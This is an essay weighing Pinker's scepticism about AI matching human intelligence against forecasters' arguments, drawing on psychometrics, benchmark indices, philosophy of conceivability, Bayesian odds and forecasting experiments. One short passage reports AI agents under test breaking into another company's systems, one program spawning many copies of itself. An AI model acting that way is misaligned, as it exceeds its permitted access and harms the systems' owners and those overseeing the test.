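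Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common element *g*, for general, and IQ tests are based on it. Alexander reminded Pinker that Pinker had written in support of this finding, and added that researchers have found something similar in rats and in comparisons between primate species. He suspects that an AI model's intelligence depends on its number of weights and the amount of its training data, much as an animal's depends on its number of nerve cells. He called the comparison speculative and said that his argument didn't depend on it. However, an African elephant's brain has about three times as many nerve cells as a person's. Most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, so, as Pinker would expect, how a brain uses its cells matters as well as how many it has.

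The commentator Richard Hanania suggested, in an email discussion with Pinker, that the long dispute over *g* may have primed people to imagine a linear scale that includes other species and machines. He may well be right. *G* describes how people differ from one another, which is not enough to explain how any one person's mind works, let alone how a computer does.

For machines, Alexander cited Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. He said they had found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores on any benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Their finding was narrower. In a 2024 paper, they collected the scores of dozens of publicly available language models on a handful of benchmarks covering general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used *principal component analysis*, a method that finds the weighted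 combination of tests on which the models differ most. One combination captured about 80% of the variation in the whole table. The figure therefore describes how much the models differed on those tests taken together, not on each benchmark separately or on tasks outside the table.

A common factor also doesn't prove that there is a single underlying ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a mind consists of 100 unrelated mechanisms, each of which is strong in some individuals and weak in others, and every test draws on 80 of them at random. Two tests will on average share 64 mechanisms, so their scores will have a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. With eight such tests, one factor accounts for

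(1 + 7 × 0.8) / 8 = 82.5%

of the variance, although the mind contains no general ability whatever. Pinker can accept Ruan and colleagues' figure and keep his mechanisms.

But Alexander's forecast doesn't depend on intelligence being a single ability either. It requires only that whatever improves the next model will improve its performance on most tasks. The common factor is fair evidence of this for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover.

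The best-known attempt to reduce AI ability to one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander likened to an IQ for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The model's expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability is 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it should score about 88%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has. This lets it compare models that never took the same tests, which is useful because older tests soon become too easy. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch's *GPT-6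 Astra* (September 2026) puts that model at 167.

The index summarises progress on benchmarks well, but it is weak evidence that ability is one quantity, because its formula gives every model a single number by design. Two models with the same index can have quite different strengths. A score of 167 also does not mean a third more intelligence than 125.8, because Epoch could have chosen a different zero and unit size.

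*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay on the site Notes from the Circus, makes a similar criticism of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, going from $10 million to $100 million adds as much intelligence as going from $100 million to $1 billion. The essay objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. It makes the same objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who described GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student, as if school grades measured intelligence in equal steps. The objection is right about the size of the steps, but it doesn't refute the claim that GPT-4 is better than GPT-2 at practically everything, because that claim only requires ranking the models.

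### Ceilings and gaps

Even a strong common factor couldn't show that ability has no ceiling. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, weight and shoe size rise together, and one factor accounts for most of the differences between children, yet they all eventually stop growing.

Alexander bases his case for further progress on the record of improvement, and he accepts that improvement will eventually level off. He argues that nobody has a compelling reason to place the limit at any particular point, such as just below human level. That is a fair answer to someone confident that the limit lies there. Chess programs improved past the best human players without pausing at human level, because nothing in the game makes that level special.

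Language models, unlike chess programs, learn largely from text that people wrote. If they were trained only to imitate that text, there would be reason to expect their ability to level off near human level, since a perfect imitator of human writing would write no better than people do. But engineers also train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result, and this training can take them beyond anything in the text. It works less well where nobody can check the result quickly, as with career advice or running a school, so their ability in those areas may stay uneven for a long time.

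Cost might also limit scaling. If Altman's formula is even roughly correct, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the money, chips and electricity used. Better methods have often made gains cheaper, but the formula doesn't imply that they will continue to.

Uneven ability does not by itself support Pinker's forecast that machines will probably always be worse than people at something. Suppose four successive models score 40, 70, 90 and 98 at mathematics and 5, 20, 45 and 75 at diagnosing leaks, while a competent person scores 70 at both. All four models are uneven, but the fourth beats the person at both tasks. None of them is at human level in the sense of resembling a person, because the model that overtakes the person at diagnosing leaks is already far ahead at mathematics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with noticing that a machine need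 not match the human pattern of abilities on its way to superintelligence.

Alexander made nearly the same argument about unevenness. He agreed that machines are now better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expected the weaknesses to disappear as machines kept improving. The argument works only if the weak abilities keep improving too. If the scores for leaks had gone 5, 20, 45 and 50 and then stopped, the machines would have remained worse than people at plumbing however good they became at mathematics. The common factor can't rule this out for work that the benchmarks don't cover, which includes most physical work and most projects that last for months.

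Pinker returned to the dispute that November. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he dated his scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Robbins credited him for treating intelligence as a mechanism rather than an elixir. Even if he is right about that, it doesn't limit how many mechanisms a machine might acquire. To support "probably always", he would need to identify an ability that people have and that machines have stopped getting better at, and explain why engineers can't change that.

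## The argument that imagining a future is no evidence for it

Pinker's remark about imagination doesn't depend on his view of intelligence, and would apply even if intelligence were a single quantity. A person can picture a household robot in detail, down to its voice and the way it folds shirts. The picture comes from memory and films, and would be just as vivid if nobody could ever build such a robot, so it is no evidence about whether anyone will.

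In 2023 Pinker extended this complaint from pictures to arguments. In an email discussion with Hanania, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he wrote that people who discuss AI as a threat to human existence ignore biology, psychology, the history of technology and every other source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He said they start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another until they are far beyond anything plausible, compounding their ignorance with each link in this "chain of hypotheticals".

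The arithmetic supports him. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about an 11% chance. But its ending may be likelier than that, because other stories can lead to it too. Vinge listed five routes to superhuman intelligence. If each had an 11% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 44%. The true figure would be lower because real routes share many obstacles, but multiplying the chances of the steps in one story still underestimates the chance of its ending.

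### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann, whose attack on exponential reasoning appeared alongside Pinker's statement, had made a more careful version of the complaint a year earlier in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), which discusses technologies that might one day give people new senses, faster minds or endless life. He noticed that writers on the ethics of these technologies often begin with an "if" about something that may never exist and continue with a "then" about what needs attention now. By the end of the sentence, they are treating the technology as inevitable.

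One of his examples is the proposal that if machine intelligence makes machines increasingly autonomous, lawmakers need to change the criminal code to hold machines responsible. In another example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the condition and claim that anyone who questions the research now is complicit in murder, however remote its chance of success.

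A prediction can also seem credible because it is compared with wilder ones, though even the mildest of ten scenarios can be very unlikely. In 2006 The Guardian described a future, thirty years off, in which people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The article assured readers that this was anything but far-fetched because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. Nordmann pointed out that the newspaper had not based this on consultations with brain scientists or medical researchers.

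Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where people did not start by holding conferences on the ethics of life under water, but first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then asked what to do about it. He also complained that enthusiasts confuse what is physically possible (what the laws of nature allow) with what is technically possible (what people can build). This is nearly the same as the distinction between what is possible in principle and what is feasible.

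Nordmann applied the criticism to AI through a passage by Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured the world in 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally probable, and compared this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. That is unfair to Bostrom, who was warning against confidence in either direction. He gave no probability, so someone who thinks human-level AI by 2050 has a 20% chance can agree with the whole passage.

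Nordmann's critics can also reply that an unlikely "if" sometimes justifies action. A family that doesn't expect a fire still insures its house because the loss would be so great. But the insurer sets the premium from records of how often houses burn down. Nordmann's complaint still holds when a writer has no such records and gives no other basis for estimating the event's probability.

He didn't want people to stop imagining. Philosophers often use improbable cases, and he thought this harmless because they learn from the cases without believing them. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald went a little further in his reply, arguing that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies as long as the people who use it make clear what kind of knowledge it is.

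### A trend drawn through two points

Extrapolation can involve a lot of imagination, though it looks more respectable because it starts from measurements. Nordmann gave an example in both essays. In 2002, people with electrodes connected to a computer could transmit 2 bits a minute by concentrating. By 2006 they could transmit 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. According to the minutes of a research workshop, such communication might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

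"A similar rate" could mean two things. If the speed kept rising by the same amount each year, it would reach 173 bits, or about 22 letters, a minute in 2020, which is far slower than speech. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters, a minute, which is far faster than speech. So although the two measurements were real, the prediction did not come from them.

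Nordmann himself doubted the forecast because the method required great concentration, and because going further would require knowing much more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported an implant that avoided the need to decode thoughts by picking up the brain's signals for moving the mouth. It let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute as she tried to talk, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, and about one word in four was wrong. The forecast for 2020 was wrong and poorly reasoned, but what it described was much less fantastic than Nordmann thought.

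In his 2008 article Nordmann also denied that technology as a whole is accelerating. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. His comparison is a useful corrective to charts that show everything rising steeply, although it depends on which inventions he counted. It matters less for AI, because a machine could equal people even if cars and medicine hardly improved.

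Nordmann had an explanation for the popularity of such ideas. Specialists are strict about extraordinary claims in their own subjects, but in a project that joins computing, physiology and brain science, each has to take the others' claims on trust, and all of them want the project to succeed. He thought this was how modest researchers "recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". So when many experts believe in the same future, someone counting them should ask how many have examined the evidence for the part that seems doubtful.

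### Fiction as evidence

The best-known warning against drawing conclusions from science fiction is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Pinker would count Yudkowsky himself among the worst offenders. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone. He begins the essay by recalling that when he mentioned advanced AI, people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

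A forecaster can say "I don't know" or assign probabilities to several possibilities, but an author has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability. Authors also choose what makes a good story. Bostrom had noted that humanity suddenly going extinct without warning may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win, but nobody makes films about it because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

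Yudkowsky's main point was about how much evidence it takes to single out one possibility. He measured evidence in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely answers. Finding the right answer among 1,024 therefore takes ten bits. The first nine leave two answers, and the last decides between them. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skips to the last step, without any evidence for choosing that future over countless others.

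People don't believe such films are prophecies. Yudkowsky observed that nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films. But people do ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war had happened on another planet and historians had studied it. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same. When someone cited a character in a novel by Vinge as evidence about what brain implants can do, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

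A novelist might agree with much of this. *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, in Scientific American, argues that a single prediction is of little use and that people need the whole range, from mass extinction to a stable utopia. Such a range can remind people of possibilities they have overlooked, but it doesn't show how probable any of them is.

Dismissing warnings about AI as science fiction became common again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An essay in the British magazine Prospect called the threat from artificial beings an old tale, and traced it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920) to the *Terminator*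 films. It quoted Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who objects to building regulations around "a future fantasy". Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" and that people worry about it mainly because of films and the entertainment industry.

These critics attack the prediction that AI will wipe people out, which differs from the prediction that it will match them. Kaplan has even argued that something like AGI may already exist.

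They may be right about where the public got the idea. If a million people fear killer robots because they saw the same film, their fear is no more evidence than the film. But an idea that began in a novel can still be true, and calling a prediction science fiction doesn't answer the reasons someone gives for it. Yudkowsky's rule also applies to people who dismiss a danger because it resembles *The Terminator*, since they are using the film as evidence against the danger.

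Kaplan does better when he discusses an actual event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He blamed a badly designed test, and said the alarming figure of a thousand agents came from one program that had started many copies of itself to work on separate problems. Others interpret the incident differently, but examining what happened can settle at least part of the disagreement.

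An article in the magazine Persuasion calls runaway superintelligence "a persistent trope of science fiction". It suggests that readers replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the argument for catastrophe and notice how much more plausible the argument sounds. The article then gives some reasons, such as the help AI could provide in developing vaccines. But the test relies on how plausible a sentence sounds, which is the sort of evidence that Pinker told people to distrust.

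### Whether what people can imagine must be possible

Pinker said that visualising a future isn't evidence that it is "even possible". Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, usually using the term *conceivability*, which means being imaginable without apparent contradiction. David Hume took the opposite view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), endorsing the maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He argued that people can form the idea of a golden mountain, so one could exist, but that they regard a mountain without a valley as impossible because they can't form the idea of it.

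Mathematics provides difficult cases for Hume. Turing's work shows that no program can correctly report, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Yet anyone can imagine such a program, at least roughly, by picturing a screen with a row of answers. The contradiction appears only when someone reasons about what the program would do if it had to inspect a program built to do the opposite of what it predicts.

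Defenders of conceivability have therefore set a stricter standard for what counts as conceiving of something. In *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), the American philosopher Stephen Yablo held that a person has to imagine a situation that they take to make the thing true. He considered Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved or refuted it. A person can imagine a computer printing out an exception and mathematicians being amazed, but that scene leaves open whether the number really is an exception, so Yablo did not count it as conceiving that the conjecture is false. He thought that conceiving of something in his sense was some evidence that it is possible, though further facts could overturn that evidence.

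Peter van Inwagen, another American philosopher, was more doubtful. In *Modal Epistemology* (1998) he allowed that people know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but he doubted that they know remote ones. His best example was transparent iron. It is easy to imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up what looks like a lump of glass, but that is imagining only a speech and a lump. To imagine transparent iron, a person would have to imagine how its atoms could let light through, in the detail a physicist would need.

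Chalmers, who set out the emulation argument, defended a stronger but heavily restricted link between conceivability and possibility in *Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?* (2002). He distinguished what seems conceivable at first from what would still seem conceivable after ideal reasoning, with no mistakes and no time limit. He argued that ideal conceivability, with further conditions, guarantees one kind of possibility. He needed this link for his work on consciousness, which argues from the conceivability of creatures physically identical to people but without experiences. His critics dispute whether the link holds and whether anyone can know that an idea would survive ideal reasoning.

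Most imagined machines would fail all three men's tests. A film robot that makes witty conversation is like the lump in the Nobel speech, because the audience hears the wit but doesn't see the mechanism that produces it. Imagining that mechanism in enough detail would be much harder, and anyone who did it would have gone a long way towards designing the machine.

Even if Hume was entirely right, that would not help an engineer much. His claim was about what is *absolutely* impossible, and many things that involve no contradiction still break the laws of physics. For example, a wheel that turns for ever and drives a mill without fuel is as easy to imagine as a golden mountain, but it is physically impossible.

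Pinker is mostly right that imagining a future doesn't show it is possible, though he slightly overstates his case if careful conceiving is some evidence. The argument that machines could in principle think depends on what computers can imitate and on the brain being a physical system, not on picturing such a machine. Pinker accepts that argument, so his disagreement with the forecasters is about likelihood rather than possibility.

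### How much imagination adds to the odds

*Bayes's rule*, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, describes how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event will happen ÷ chance of the evidence if it won't)

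The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the evidence is worthless, because people would see it equally often whether the hypothesis was true or false. Pinker's claim that imagining a future is no evidence for it amounts to saying that this ratio is 1.

It may be a little higher. People who want something may imagine it first and then work to build it, as rocket engineers who had read Jules Verne did. Suppose that technologies which eventually arrive were imagined beforehand 1.5 times as often as technologies which never do. Take 10,000 conceivable technologies, and suppose that 2% will arrive within some period:

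| | Someone imagined it | Nobody imagined it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will arrive | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Will not arrive | 3,920 | 5,880 | 9,800 |
| Total | 4,040 | 5,960 | 10,000 |

In this invented example, people imagined 60% of the technologies that will arrive and 40% of those that won't. Of the 4,040 they imagined, 120 will arrive, or just under 3%. Learning that someone has imagined a technology therefore raises the probability that it will arrive from 2% to about 3%. Imagining a technology is thus evidence that it will arrive, but very poor evidence, since about 97 of every 100 imagined technologies never do.

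Nobody knows the real ratio, because nobody can list the technologies that no one has thought of. It could even be below 1. Storytellers prefer spectacular inventions such as domed cities, but many of the inventions that changed people's lives were dull ones that few novelists imagined, such as the shipping container. If technologies that arrive were imagined less often than those that don't, the fact that someone had imagined a technology would count slightly against its arrival.

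Forecasters have another reason to ignore the gain from 2% to 3%. People only ask about futures that someone has already imagined. A forecaster who wants a starting probability will usually look at how often imagined technologies arrived in the past, and will get 3% from the left-hand column of the table. That figure already accounts for the technology having been imagined, so multiplying the odds by 1.5 again, which gives about 4.4%, counts the same evidence twice.

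Other evidence can have a much larger effect. Suppose that 40% of the technologies that will arrive already have a working prototype, compared with 2% of those that won't. The ratio is 20, and a prototype raises a probability of 2% to about 29%. An engineer with a prototype has usually imagined the finished product too, but the prototype is the reason to change one's mind. Forecasters generally reply to Pinker that they have this better kind of evidence.

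### What imagining does to judgement

Psychologists have found that people often can't imagine a future without changing their expectations, though they should be able to if imagining it is such poor evidence. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge uncertain events using a few mental shortcuts, called heuristics. One is *availability*, which means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. For example, someone judging whether a politician will lose an election may think of ways she could lose support, and the more easily these come to mind, the more likely her defeat will seem.

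Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates, those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

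In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous season's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major postseason bowl game, but the effect did not appear in their predictions of how many games it would win and lose. These rather inconsistent results suggest that imagination has less influence when people have to commit to a definite record.

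Carroll also asked some students in both experiments to explain how the imagined outcome had come about. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem likelier because people invent causes for it. But the students who explained the outcome judged its likelihood no differently from those who only imagined it, so imagining it was apparently enough to make it seem likelier.

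In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported that the effect extended to events in people's own lives and to their behaviour. Participants who imagined being arrested for a crime, or winning a contest, came to think it more likely that this would happen to them. In another experiment, homeowners either heard about the advantages of cable television or imagined themselves enjoying them. When the cable company later offered them a subscription, about 47% of those who had imagined using the service signed up, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about it. However, deciding to buy something is different from judging how probable it is, and imagining the service may simply have made the homeowners want it.

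*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985, reprinted 2012) reports the most useful experiment of the group, which tested what happens when people try to imagine something and find it difficult. The researchers told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. For some, the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, aching muscles and low energy. For others, they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Some of the students only read the description, while others also imagined having the disease.

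Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, but those who imagined the obscure symptoms thought it less likely than students who had only read about them. The students seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the symptoms as a sign that the disease was improbable, although how easily a person can picture an inflamed liver is unrelated to their chance of getting one.

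The feeling of ease may be only part of the cause of such effects. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) reviewed the large literature on a related effect, in which people who have to list many examples of something find it difficult and then judge it to be rarer than people who list only a few do. Ease appeared to explain part of that effect but not all. The experiments on imagining are old and mostly used students, so they are better evidence of the direction of imagining's effect than of its size.

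These studies also measure only whether beliefs change, not whether the new beliefs are wrong. Carter won in 1976, so the students who had imagined his victory ended up closer to the truth, even though imagining it gave them no good reason to expect it.

### A detailed story and one of its parts

Details make a story easier to picture, but every added detail is another thing that could fail to happen. Tversky and Kahneman tested whether this misleads experts too. In July 1982 they gave questions to 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations.

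The second event can't be more probable than the first. Whenever there is both an invasion and a suspension, there is a suspension, and there might also be one for some other reason. Yet the average estimates, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, went the other way:

| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |

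The longer story seemed more than three times as likely as one of its parts. The same thing happened, to a lesser extent, when some of the forecasters estimated the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption and others estimated the chance of a steep rise in oil prices followed by such a fall. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

No individual forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Some later critics of the research have argued that people make the mistake less often when they see the two possibilities side by side as numbers of cases. The mistake is also understandable, because a forecaster asked about a suspension of relations may not think of any reason for one. The invasion supplies a reason, and the rest of the story then seems natural. Forecasters in the first group should have considered an invasion of Poland among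 the possible causes, but they could do so only if they thought of it.

This is the best experimental support for Pinker's complaint about chains of hypotheticals. Adding a company, a breakthrough and a date to an account of how machines will overtake people makes it more persuasive, but each added detail makes it less probable. The same is true of a detailed account of how progress will stall because investors panic and governments intervene.

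However, the experiment also shows how scenarios can help. The forecasters who read about Poland considered a cause that the others had probably missed. If they had then estimated the chance of a suspension from *any* cause, the story might have improved their judgement.

### No evidence either way

Pinker's objection works against anyone who believes in a future because they can picture it vividly. Once they stop treating the picture as evidence, its likelihood ratio becomes 1 and their probability returns to what the other evidence supports. That could be 2% or 60%, and the objection is no reason to prefer the lower figure.

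Nordmann sometimes overlooks this. He describes the future of enhanced human minds as "unknown and unknowable", but also as improbable. If it is unknowable, he can't judge its probability any better than the enthusiasts can. He is entitled to ask them for evidence before they demand action, but their failure to provide any would not be evidence that they are wrong.

The experiments are a reason for sceptics to be cautious too. The students who struggled to picture an inflamed liver took the difficulty as a sign that they were safe. A mind much better than any person's is at least as hard to picture, and some people may think it unlikely for that reason alone.

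In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker conceded that experts have "comically dismissed" advances that quickly happened. He added that this "cuts both ways", because experts have also announced advances that never came, and he again mentioned nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities. By then he was arguing from what had happened to earlier predictions, which is a better basis for doubt than the argument about imagination. How much it supports "never, ever" depends on how often such predictions have failed. A few memorable failures can't establish that rate, because they too are the ones that come easily to mind.

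## How forecasters answer the objection

A forecaster can agree with Pinker that imagining a future doesn't make it likely and still find the exercise useful, because it gives people something to test. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Nobody accepted the ring because of the dream, but a symmetrical ring implied that replacing two of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with chlorine could produce exactly three different compounds, and chemists could test that by counting them.

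On this view, forecasters can use imagination to form a hypothesis, and they have to find the evidence elsewhere. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks they shouldn't imagine things at all, but forecasters who give it are agreeing with most of what Pinker said.

### Scenarios in war and business

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios of nuclear wars. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no records to study. He argued in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that a scenario makes analysts work through details they would otherwise skip. For example, a planner who assumes that the two sides will negotiate after the first missiles land has to decide who will negotiate if both capitals are in ruins. Kahn insisted that his scenarios were not predictions.

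The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method, and its planner Pierre Wack described the results in the Harvard Business Review in 1985. Around 1970 most of the industry expected demand for oil to keep growing steadily at low prices. Wack's team considered what the governments that owned the oil would want. Some, such as Saudi Arabia's, would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave oil in the ground until the price rose. In 1972 the team gave Shell's managers several stories about the future, including one in which the price jumped. The team also found that business could go on as usual only if an unlikely combination of events occurred. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their supplies, and within a few months the price had roughly quadrupled.

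Wack's team had good evidence about the producers' finances, and the story mainly helped busy managers take that evidence seriously. Shell's case is also a single famous success, told by the man responsible for it, and companies rarely publicise scenarios that proved useless. Shell's planners deliberately avoided assigning probabilities to their stories, so nobody can score them as forecasts. A scenario with dates, such as *AI 2027*, is easier to check.

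The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation on other grounds in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008). Writers such as Nordmann regard ethical concern as a scarce resource that speculation wastes. Roache replied that excluding every unacceptably speculative scenario from ethical debate would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

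She has a point about timing. If people may discuss a technology only once it is certain to arrive, they will often start after its developers have made the important decisions. And someone has to examine a scenario before anyone can judge that it is too speculative. A later paper, *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. But these reasons for thinking about a possible future apply equally whether its chance of happening is 1% or 60%. Nordmann could still ask how a society with limited time should choose among thousands of imagined futures, which requires at least a rough idea of their probabilities.

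### Saying that something cannot be done

Forecasters also reply that people have often declared a thing impossible only because they couldn't see how anyone would do it. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), divided such mistakes into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, a person has all the relevant facts but refuses to believe where they lead. His example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible after others had published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a *failure of imagination*, a person reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Within a few decades astronomers were doing so with the spectroscope, which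 spreads light into its colours and reveals the lines that each element leaves.

Clarke also told the story of Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that failed because nobody at the time could cut its gears accurately enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer accepted that the machine was possible in principle but thought it would never be feasible, writing that it "doubtless will forever remain, a theoretical possibility". By the time Clarke was writing, thousands of machines worked on Babbage's principles.

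His best-documented case is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released more than thirty times the energy it had carried, but only about one proton in a hundred million did so. The beam used roughly three million times as much energy as the reactions released, so Rutherford was right that no one could run a power station that way.

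According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford also understood the atom's immense reserves of energy better than anyone, and feared that people might release them before they had learned to live in peace. Clarke puts Rutherford's mistake down to a lack of imagination, because he did not allow for a reaction that would give out more energy than it took to start. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of one. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split nucleus could split two more. Szilard had no idea which element would do this. Five years later chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits when neutrons hit it, and in December 1942 physicists in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction.

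Rutherford's evidence ruled out one method, but he stated his conclusion as if it covered every method. Some arguments against thinking machines have the same fault. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not produce common sense, but he drew a conclusion about digital computers in general.

Szilard's idea was not evidence in 1933 that atomic power would work. If no element had behaved as he imagined, he would have held a patent on something that didn't work. Clarke chose his examples because the doubters turned out to be wrong. He could have filled another chapter with doubters who were right, such as those who told inventors that perpetual motion machines would fail. He proposed a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong", but he never counted the cases. He also thought that too much imagination is much rarer than too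 little, whereas Pinker's list of domed cities and jet packs suggests the opposite. Clarke himself could imagine too much. In a talk from about 1970, he said that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably" exist by 2001, and that within a few decades people could breed an animal, perhaps from chimpanzees, intelligent enough to do the housework.

### A probability without a picture

Pinker's objection does not apply to a forecast made without imagining the future. Davidson (2021) tried to estimate the chance of AGI in this way in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned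 only how much effort was going into it and that nobody had yet succeeded.

The simplest version treats each year as one attempt. Every attempt has the same chance of success, but no one knows what that chance is, so the forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after each failure. Suppose the guess for the first year is 1 in *N*. On Davidson's preferred assumptions, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

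1 / (*N* + *n*)

By the end of 2026, researchers will have had 70 years without producing AGI, unless somebody produces it in the next few weeks. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, so the chance of failure is 369/370. If 2027 fails too, the chance of failure in 2028 is 370/371, and so on. The chance that all ten years from 2027 to 2036 fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

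because every number in between cancels. The chance of success within the ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%. Other starting guesses give other answers:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10/81, or 12.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 10/129, or 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10/179, or 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 10/379, or 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10/1,079, or 0.9% |
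| 1 in 3,000 | 10/3,079, or 0.3% |

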